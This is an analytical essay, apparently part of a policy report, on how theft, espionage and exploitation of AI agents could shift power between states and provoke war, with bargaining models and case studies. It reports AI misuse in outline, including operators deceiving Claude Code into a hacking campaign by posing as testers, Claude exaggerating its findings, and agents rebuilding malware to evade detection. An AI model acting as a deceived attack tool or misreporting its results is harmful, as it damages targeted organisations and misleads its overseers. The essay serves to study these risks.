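| 29 October 2026 | about $6.3 billion | Binance theft alone |

The two estimates for 2025 cover almost the same months but differ by at least a fifth because investigators disagree about which thefts to attribute to North Korea. The Binance theft was larger than everything the UN panel and the monitoring team had counted over the previous almost nine years. North Korea may well have spent some of its earlier gains on training more hackers, which would make the gains compound, but the totals alone aren't enough to prove it. A few huge thefts dominate them, and the amounts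 held by exchanges have also grown.

The Binance theft also shows how fast a correction can be. Within a day, Tether, Circle and other companies helped freeze close to $3 billion, nearly half of the stolen funds. The FBI also asked the industry to block transactions linked to 628 addresses. The thieves were left with roughly $3.3 billion, which is still more than twice the size of the Bybit theft. If they spend it all, they will have gained about a tenth of North Korea's annual economic output, which South Korea's central bank puts at roughly $30 billion.

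By early November, Binance had replaced about 95% of the stolen assets with its own money. Its customers got nearly everything back, but this took nothing away from North Korea. Insurance or company reserves can make a loss look fully corrected while the adversary keeps its gain.

North Korea also places workers in foreign companies under false identities. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* reports that the security company TrendAI found such workers using AI to alter their faces on camera and answer technical questions in interviews. The US Department of Justice disclosed a scheme that reached more than 100 American companies. The workers earn wages for the regime and gain access to their employers' systems. In at least one case, they obtained sensitive technical information from a defence contractor developing AI-powered equipment. TrendAI's research doesn't establish that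 AI helped the workers get every job.

### How much of the money pays for weapons

US agencies have repeatedly called stolen cryptocurrency a major source of funding for North Korea's weapons (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). In 2023 Anne Neuberger, then a US deputy national security adviser, said that cyber attacks and cryptocurrency theft had funded about half of the country's missile programme. The UN panel's report of March 2024 cited a government estimate that illicit cyber activity paid for 40% of North Korea's weapons of mass destruction programmes.

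Outsiders can't check these figures. Analysts can follow stolen coins from one address to the next because the records are public, but the trail usually ends when a broker exchanges the coins for ordinary money. After that, estimates depend on intelligence about what the regime earns and buys, and governments publish very little of it. The monitoring team did report some direct links, including North Koreans using a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar to settle deals in military equipment and in copper for munitions.

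Better intelligence would not remove all of the uncertainty, because money is interchangeable. The monitoring team estimated that theft brought in about a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024. With $1.2 billion stolen, that implies a total of about $3.6 billion, of which $2.4 billion came from other sources. Suppose the weapons programmes needed $1.5 billion in foreign currency that year. There are at least three ways to work out how much of this the theft paid for:

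| Method | Share of weapons spending paid for by theft |
|---|---|
| Assume all the stolen money went to weapons | 80% |
| Assume weapons used the same mix of money as everything else | 33% |
| Ask what the regime would have cut without the theft, if it puts weapons first | 0% |

The last method comes closest to measuring a shift of power, because it compares the regime's actual strength with what it would have had without the theft. A government that cares most about its weapons might have bought just as many and imported less food, fuel or luxury goods. The effect on its strength is probably above zero, since a poorer regime would eventually have to cut something it values, but none of the official percentages measures that effect.

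Stolen cryptocurrency may have helped North Korea expand and maintain its nuclear deterrent, but did not create it. The country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and its first intercontinental missiles in 2017, before most of the large cryptocurrency thefts.

Theft could also give North Korea leverage even if none of the money went to missiles. Sanctions are supposed to make a country accept other countries' demands by harming its economy if it refuses. A country that can steal a few billion dollars a year can better withstand that harm, so sanctions are less likely to win concessions. The diplomatic record is consistent with this. In 2019, North Korea's leader Kim Jong Un met the US president in Hanoi and sought relief from sanctions. In September 2025 he said he would talk only if the United States stopped insisting that he give up nuclear weapons. But since 2023 North Korea has also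 sold large quantities of arms to Russia, and that income also makes it easier to refuse demands. The case passes the test for a shift of power in kind, since the regime can hold out for better terms, but nobody can yet say how much of the change is due to theft.

### Stolen designs

A stolen design, unlike money, is useful only to someone with the skill to build from it. How much that skill matters varies greatly from case to case.

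The Soviet atomic bomb is probably the best example of espionage that changed the balance of power between states. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists who could check and use the information, and the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved it one to two years. No payment could restore the American monopoly once it was lost, but the United States would soon have lost it even without the spying.

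Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson (2020) measured the effect of espionage unusually well in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, by comparing records of the information that East German informants sent home between 1970 and 1989 with productivity in each industry. They estimate that without the spying, the average productivity gap between West and East Germany at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. A relatively small number of high-quality items brought most of the benefit, and industries already close to the West German level gained most. Twenty years of theft made a real difference to East German industry, but not nearly enough to save the state, which ceased to exist in 1990.

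Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become harder to copy since then, because they are now so complex that plans leave out much of what engineers learn through years of building and testing. China's J-20 fighter, for instance, lagged behind the American F-22 despite extensive spying on US aircraft programmes, particularly in its engines. China has since put its own improved engines into the J-20, so inexperience seems to have delayed China more than stopped it.

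US officials worry about AI for similar reasons. In July 2023, according to VOA's *FBI Warns About China Theft of US AI Technology*, they told reporters that much of China's progress in AI rested on technology it had stolen or otherwise acquired. China denied this. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, added that China could use stolen data to build AI for even more powerful hacking. In the formula above, he was claiming that $k$ is large. He offered no measurement, and others point to a high $d$ instead. Evenimentul Zilei, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that even the newest AI programs would be out of date within months if China obtained them. If so, a single theft would bring only a brief advantage. Continuous access is worth more, which helps explain why distillation campaigns continue after each new model.

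East Germany's experience suggests that adversaries with capable engineers would gain the most from stealing technical information through another state's AI agents, and that a few documents might account for most of the gain. If so, limiting the average loss would not protect against the thefts that matter most. A ministry might do better to give its agents no access to its few most valuable designs.

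### AI as a tool and as a deceived helper

In 2025, AI systems began to do much of the work of espionage. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The operators had to check Claude's work because it exaggerated its results, sometimes presenting public information as a secret discovery.

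The operators deceived Claude by posing as a security firm running legitimate tests. The organisations that suffered losses had never asked Claude to act for them. The campaign is evidence that a state-backed adversary can deceive a capable AI agent, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent would sign away its own principal's assets.

A year later, attackers often did not need to deceive anyone. ARTEX, an open-source program that directs a team of AI agents through a break-in, appeared in July 2026. Its developer said it was for authorised security tests. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on 13 November, a variety of attackers had been using it since at least August. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. ARTEX works with models from many companies, but attackers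 have mostly connected it to Chinese ones, which are cheap and had no visible safeguards against requests presented as security testing. The developer withdrew the program on 8 October, but copies kept circulating, so the withdrawal was a weaker correction than fixing an agent that a single company controls.

The number of organisations attacked is much larger than the number known to have suffered a breach:

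| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | about 30 | a small number |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, using ARTEX in 2026 | more than 200, in 14 countries | at least 9 |
| Customers of the software company ConnectWise, October 2026 | more than 2,250 | at least 162 |

The counts for 2026 come from security companies, as cited in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The FBI's alert said the ConnectWise attack enabled access to all 2,250 customers, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that this figure refers to attempts. The known success rates are about 4.5% for Vapor Panda and 7% for the ConnectWise attack, although some victims may not have noticed a breach. Rates that low would discourage a team attacking each target by hand, but they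 matter less when software makes the attempts, because doubling the number of targets takes little extra work and roughly doubles the number of breaches.

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets (Help Net Security, *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, 2026). On 16 November, it reported finding a system that looked for flaws in popular web applications and attacked them with no human involved (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). The evidence came from one exposed server with notes in Russian, and its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Nothing published ties the system to a government, so the finding shows what attackers can now do, but not that any state has gained from it.

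Google also found Chinese espionage groups experimenting with such tools, including one building its own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months.

Maschmeyer's trilemma still applies to these tools. Google's analysts found that attackers were giving up stealth to gain speed, and that their tools left plenty of traces for defenders to find. The tools also mostly use weaknesses that defenders already know how to fix, which supports the argument that losses are bounded, at least for organisations that install updates promptly. But LBC describes a Russian-linked campaign, still directed by people, in which AI agents rebuilt malicious software each time security systems detected it, until it went undetected. If that becomes common, detecting an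 attack will give the victim less time than it used to.

Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports Google's finding that a North Korean group targeted cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe by tampering with the set-up of the victims' own AI coding tools. The attackers altered the software around these tools rather than persuading them to accept a bad bargain, so better bargaining skills would not have helped.

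### The reported breaches of US agencies

Many US government bodies disclosed breaches in autumn 2026. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) lists the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA, the FBI and others. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that attackers had used ARTEX and similar tools against some federal agencies. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) refers to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, but does not name the victims or attribute the attacks to any country. CISA declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected.

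On 4 December, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using ARTEX in several of these breaches. Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool* summarises the report, which concerned the FBI's National Crime Information Center, the Department of Agriculture, and an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information. Officials said they had become "more confident" that the hackers were linked to China. None of the agencies had publicly confirmed this by that evening.

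The use of ARTEX in these breaches and the connection to China therefore both remain suspicions. Microsoft has said that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, uses ARTEX, but so do criminals, and anyone can obtain a copy. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* notes that the FBI's alert did not connect ARTEX to the breaches of US agencies. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation and said that China opposes and cracks down on hacking, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

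If the suspicions are right, the attackers used AI as a tool against government computers and didn't persuade an agency's own AI agent to hand anything over. The breaches would show that a rival can use AI to reach several parts of a government in quick succession, so a single adversary could collect what several agencies lose. They would not be evidence that governments' own agents are easy to exploit.

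It is also unclear how much the attackers gained. A US official told the Associated Press that the CIA system held no classified information, and investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive from the other systems. The National Crime Information Center keeps records that police use to check for wanted people and stolen property, so a foreign intelligence service with a copy could find out whether the police were looking for one of its own people. But the records change daily, so the copy would gradually lose its value unless the service kept its access.

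The United States also spies on China, as President Trump said on Fox News while playing down the matter. He added that he thought Americans were better at it. If both sides steal secrets of similar value, neither gains much relative leverage, even if each side's losses look large. The public record can't show which side is ahead because governments announce some of the breaches they suffer but almost none of those they carry out.

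## How a shift of power through exploitation can lead to conflict

Exploitation can lead to catastrophe in two ways, although it is usually expected only to cost money, with catastrophe coming only from open conflict. A long series of small losses can weaken one side until it has to accept whatever its rival demands, without a war. Or one side can expect to lose much of its strength and start a war while it still has a good chance of winning. The second is harder to explain, because both sides know that war is destructive and would do better to agree to its likely result without fighting.

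### Why a coming decline can start a war

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that if fighting destroys part of what two states are fighting over, some peaceful division must leave both of them better off than war would. He finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on one. They may have an incentive to hide or exaggerate what they know about their own strength or resolve. Or they may agree about all the facts but be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party can't bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger.

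The radio supplier has a small-scale commitment problem. It can promise the ministry that it will keep charging 72.5 after its competitor closes, but a year later it could get 80. The ministry can ask a court to enforce a written promise, but there is usually nobody who can enforce such a promise between states.

In a preventive war, a declining state attacks to stop its rival from growing stronger. Fearon argues that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1990, for example, if Iraq had moved on from Kuwait to Saudi Arabia, it would have gained a great deal of leverage over American oil supplies, though it still would not have invaded the United States. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have offered not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that once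 it was stronger.

Scholars disagree about how often this happens. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, while the political scientist Jack Levy argues that fear of decline is rarely enough by itself to cause a war. Fearon's view of 1914 is closer to Levy's. He thinks fear of Russia made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but that it is hard to blame the war on that fear alone.

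### How large the fall has to be

In Fearon's model, two states divide a resource that yields 1 in every round. The declining side would win a war today with probability $p$. It knows that this will fall to $p-\Delta$ in the next round and stay there. As before, $\delta$ is the discount factor, $c$ is the declining side's cost of war, and the winner keeps everything for good. Fighting now is therefore worth

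$$\frac{p}{1-\delta}-c.$$

If the declining side waits, the most its rival can give it in the meantime is the whole resource for one round, which is worth 1. After that, the rising side makes take-it-or-leave-it demands that leave the declining side with only what it could get by fighting at the worse odds. So waiting is worth at most

$$1+\delta\left(\frac{p-\Delta}{1-\delta}-c\right).$$

The declining side fights now if the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

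$$\frac{\delta\Delta}{1-\delta}>1-p+(1-\delta)c.$$

The left side is what it will lose in later bargaining because of the fall, and the right side is the most it can gain from one generous round before the fall. (Fearon writes the same condition using the rising side's chances of winning.) With $\delta=0.9$, $p=0.5$ and $c=1$, fighting is worth 4 and waiting is worth at most $4.6-9\Delta$, so a fall of more than about 0.067 leads to war.

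That is a surprisingly small fall, and it depends on who benefits from peace later. Avoiding a war saves both sides its costs, and in this version the rising side keeps all of the savings. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be what the rising and declining sides can each secure by fighting, and $B$ the value of everything they have to divide. War follows, whoever makes the offers, if

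$$\delta M_1(t+1)-M_1(t)>B-\left[M_1(t)+M_2(t)\right].$$

In words, the rising side's gain in strength is larger than what the two sides save by staying at peace. If war costs each of them 1, the same example gives a much higher threshold:

| Who keeps the savings from peace after the shift | Fall that leads to war |
|---|---|
| The rising side keeps everything | more than 0.067 |
| The two sides split them equally | more than 0.167 |
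| The declining side keeps everything | more than 0.267 |

A much larger fall need not cause a war if it comes in small steps. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight steps of 0.05, and the rising side makes all the demands. Each step is below the threshold, so the rising side can always offer enough to avoid war. The declining side gets 85% of the resource in the first round, 80% in the second, and so on down to 50% in the eighth, and then nothing. These shares have a total present value of 4, exactly what the declining side would get by fighting at the start, so it never has a reason to fight. Peace holds in Fearon's later model of salami tactics for a similar reason.

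The speed of the fall matters as well as its size. If the fall arrived after a tenth of a round, the rising side would have only a tenth as long to compensate its rival, and a fall of about 0.006 would be enough to cause a war. In the earlier offence-dominant example, an advantage grew by about 3.4% per round. If the odds of winning shifted at that rate, even a gap of 0.5 would widen by only 0.017 in a round, too slowly to cause a war. If the gap doubled every round, a gap of 0.07 would be enough to cause one. This suggests that the weaker side tends to be displaced peacefully when an advantage compounds slowly, and is more likely to fight when it compounds very fast.

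Powell also shows that if war destroys a share $d$ of the benefits, a sudden jump in the odds has to be at least $d/(1-d)$ to cause war, even if the two sides are patient. Fearon's later model can give the impression that any jump is enough between patient sides, because it treats the cost of war as a fixed sum, which becomes trivial next to an endless stream of benefits. For a war that destroys a fifth of the benefits, the jump has to be at least 0.25. Very few single contracts would change a state's odds by that much.

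### What secrecy changes

So far, the declining side has known that it would lose power, but a victim of exploitation often doesn't know this. The cases in the table have the same total fall, from 0.5 to 0.1, and differ only in what the declining side knows. The rising side again makes all the demands.

| What the losing side knows | What happens | Value to the losing side | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
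| It sees each step of 0.05 coming | The rival compensates it, and there is no war | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| It notices nothing until the whole fall is complete | It accepts 40% for eight rounds, then gets nothing | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| It learns at the start that the whole fall will arrive next round | It fights | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In the second row, the losing side thinks its odds are still even, so it settles for the 40% that even odds would justify. Because the shift is secret, the victim has no chance to respond with a preventive war, and the rival avoids giving the compensation it otherwise would have. The rival does worst if the victim catches it early. If early discovery and complete secrecy were the only possibilities, a rival would do better on average by hiding its gains than by growing openly, as long as the chance of discovery was below about 46%.

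The third row is the dangerous case. Suppose a state learns that its AI agents have been leaking details of its air defences for years, and that its rival needs one more year to build a weapon that exploits those details. Each leak may have been minor, but the state now faces all of their effects at once. In the example, the losing side would get 4 from fighting but only 1 from waiting.

The same year also gives it time to redesign the defences, which reduces $\Delta$ without a war. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a similar structure, though it involved no theft. According to *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011), the Soviet Union would have become much stronger in negotiations as soon as its missiles in Cuba became operational. The two sides avoided war by bargaining over the missiles themselves.

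If the victim discovers the shift only once it is complete, fighting can't prevent any further loss of power. In the example, fighting at odds of 0.1 is worth nothing to the losing side. The victim may still fight because it is angry or expects the exploitation to continue. Fearon notes that states sometimes fight wars they expect to lose to deter others from making demands, and suggests Finland and the Chechens as examples. Powell adds that a government may choose war over a settlement that would benefit the country more if winning would improve the government's own chance of staying in power. A government that has just admitted to losing its secrets might well be in that position.

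Hidden gains can also lead the rival to start a war. After the eight unnoticed steps, the rival knows that it would win with probability 0.9, so war is worth 8 to it. The victim still believes that war is worth 4 to it and won't accept less. Together they want at least 12, but there is only 10 to divide, so the rival has to either prove its strength or fight. With these costs of war, this happens once the hidden gain in the rival's probability of winning exceeds 0.2.

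A state that gains an advantage from secret information can find it difficult to prove this to its rival. Before their war of 1904, Russia was almost certain it could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan's much better intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians would not have believed an announcement alone, and a detailed explanation might have spoiled the attack. A rival that has extracted a ministry's secrets from its AI agents would have the same difficulty, because the ministry would change anything the rival showed it knew about.

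In principle, the ministry could infer from its rival's unusual confidence that something was wrong. Fearon doubts that leaders do this in practice. He knew of no clear case in which a government in a crisis treated an opponent's tough bargaining position as evidence that the opponent was militarily stronger than expected.

### What usually keeps the peace

Chadefaux gives the most direct answer to the commitment problem. A rising state that frightens its rival can give up some of its future strength in advance. In his model, two states bargain over both a resource and the capabilities that would decide a war, and war never happens, no matter how large or fast the shift in power. States have made such concessions. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped warships it was already building, which reassured Britain and Japan. In the eighteenth century, the French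 minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack.

Some gains from exploitation are easier to give up than others. A rival can hand back a port, sell a factory or release a buyer from an exclusive contract, but it can't unlearn a secret. Chadefaux lists knowledge among the capabilities that are typically impossible to give up. He thinks this matters less than it seems to, because knowledge mostly adds to the value of material strength. In one of his illustrations, power is $M^{\alpha}I^{1-\alpha}$, where $M$ is material capabilities and $I$ is immaterial ones. If $\alpha$ is one half and stolen knowledge raises $I$ by a quarter, the thief can return to its old level of power by cutting $M$ by a fifth. For example, it could keep a stolen design but agree not to build a factory to use it.

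Such a deal also requires the thief to admit to the theft, or at least negotiate as though it had, and the victim to be able to count factories. Chadefaux also finds that bargaining can fail if the two sides value the future differently. A rising state that cares mostly about the present won't make the large concessions today that would reassure a patient rival. In his dissertation, *Negotiating Power* (Chadefaux, 2009), he adds that costs involving third parties can prevent an agreement. A state might be unwilling to give up weapons it holds against one neighbour if that would leave it exposed to another.

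States also tolerate a lot of espionage. Neither the 2015 theft of US personnel files nor the spying that sped up the Soviet atomic bomb led to a war. The model explains some of this tolerance. Most thefts barely change the odds of winning, and both sides spy. But these cases provide little evidence about how states would respond to much larger or faster shifts in power.

The cost of war is probably the strongest reason to expect peace between nuclear powers. In the example, fighting now is worth $5-c$, and the rising side can always offer one full round, worth 1. If $c$ is 4 or more, the declining side won't fight, however far its power is going to fall. A cost of 4 is 40% of the resource's total value, and a nuclear war would surely cost more than 40% of what is at stake in any dispute over trade or technology.

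Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would "drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship, and wondered whether the country might have a duty to start a war at the best moment. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a separate motive for war, in which a state can hold off its rival but finds the permanent expense worse than a fight. A government that had to guard thousands of AI agents forever would face a mild version of this problem, though it is hard to imagine it going to war over that alone.

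A declining state also has options short of war. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that advanced AI won't end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, so even one with a huge economic lead could not safely invade another. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that a state that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may still act to prevent it. It could use cyber attacks, sabotage or assassination, which are hard to attribute. For an attacker that expects to stay anonymous, $c$ is low. Sabotage of a rival's data centres therefore seems a more likely response to an expected shift in power than an open attack, although it could lead to one.

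### Fear of powerful AI

The largest shift that governments now discuss would come from a state's own progress in AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the fear that the United States might gain a "decisive strategic advantage" by using AI systems that outperform people at most mental work. They define this advantage as the ability to get its way by every available means and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that this is possible. But if other governments believed it was, they might consider a preventive war, and some might risk nuclear escalation to avoid losing their independence. Patell and Guest report that researchers disagree dramatically about how likely this is.

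Exploitation could add to this fear. If a state learned that a rival had exploited the state's own AI agents to obtain a leading model or a chip design, it might conclude that the rival was much closer to its final advance than it had thought. A modest theft could then prompt a response out of proportion to its direct effect.

Patell and Guest propose that a country in the lead could reassure others by showing restraint, but they explain why this is hard. A promise made today may mean little once the country is powerful enough to ignore everybody else. Its leaders may also be replaced or change their minds. Paying a large sum up front to prove good intentions doesn't help, because an aggressive state would pay it too if that stopped others from attacking before it was ready.

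Patell and Guest are more hopeful about costs that a state recovers only if it keeps its word, such as assets placed with a third party. In the earlier model, if the declining side expects a fall of 0.1, waiting is worth at most 3.7 to it and fighting is worth 4. The rising side can keep the peace by promising to leave it about 0.33 more from the next round on. A deposit slightly larger than that, only 3% of the resource's value, would make the promise believable. The two sides would still need to find someone they both trusted to hold the deposit. Patell and Guest also warn that when the advantage is decisive, the gains from breaking the promise could outweigh even a very large deposit.

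A developer could also limit what its AI systems will do, for instance by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how its models should behave. Other governments would struggle to check this, since they would have to verify the known systems and rule out secret ones. But Patell and Guest think partial reassurance may be enough, because a government that isn't sure a decisive advantage is possible, or that its rival would abuse one, needs less convincing to decide against war.

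Some proposals rely more on making shifts less harmful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to a plan for great powers to threaten to attack each other's AI projects. An advantage of resilience is that a country can build it without trusting anyone.

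### Naive and hard-line agents

Shifts of power weaken the earlier case for flexible agents. A naive agent may give up a fallback or reveal a secret, and so later force its principal to choose between submission and war. This doesn't mean that the agent should refuse to give way.

Fearon analyses a single round of bargaining in which one side makes a final demand without knowing how costly a war would be for the other. A higher demand brings better terms if the other side accepts, but makes the other side more likely to fight. Suppose each side is equally likely to win, war would cost the demanding side 0.1 of the stake, and the other side's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.5. The demanding side then does best by demanding 0.7 of the stake. This carries a 40% risk of war, but yields 0.58 on average, compared with 0.50 from the highest demand that the other side would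 always accept.

Now suppose the principal would really lose 0.6 from a war, but the agent counts only 0.1 of that loss. The agent still demands 0.7, and the average result drops to 0.38, which is worse than the safe demand would have achieved. A developer could easily train an agent to make this mistake by rewarding it for the terms of its deals, because most of the damage from a diplomatic crisis would never appear in the agent's score.

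Refusing a small concession can be just as risky as making a large demand. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. They had good reason to expect this, since he had just done the same in the Baltic states. The refusal led to a damaging war that, in Fearon's view, both sides clearly wished to avoid. An agent with a simple rule never to concede anything of military value would also have refused, as would many sensible diplomats.

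An expected-loss comparison with invented numbers shows which assumptions matter most. A naive agent gives away 10 a year in bad deals and has a 1% chance each year of causing a shift of power. Such a shift costs 1,000 and has a 5% chance of leading to a conflict that costs 10,000. A hard-line agent misses good deals worth 4 a year and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing the same kind of conflict.

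| Assumptions | Naive agent's expected yearly loss | Hard-line agent's expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore shifts of power | 10 | 14 |
| Count shifts of power and the conflicts they cause | 25 | 14 |
| Count them, but the principal stops nine out of ten in time | 11.5 | 14 |
| Count them, but the hard-line agent causes conflicts three times as often | 25 | 34 |
| Count them, but a conflict costs five times as much | 45 | 54 |

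Counting shifts of power reverses the original ranking in favor of the hard-line agent, and each of the last three rows restores it. The principal would need to stop about 73% of the shifts to make the naive agent the better choice. In the last row, a costlier conflict makes both agents worse, but the hard-line agent causes conflicts twice as often, so it loses more from the increase and becomes the worse choice once a conflict costs more than 32,000. If conflict is costly enough, the choice depends only on which agent makes it more likely, and nobody has measured that for either kind.

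A designer doesn't have to choose between these two. An agent could be strict only about the few commitments that shift power, and it could respond to a suspicious demand by pausing to ask an official instead of rejecting it outright. The pause gives the principal a chance to find out whether the other side is bluffing before anyone has to back down.
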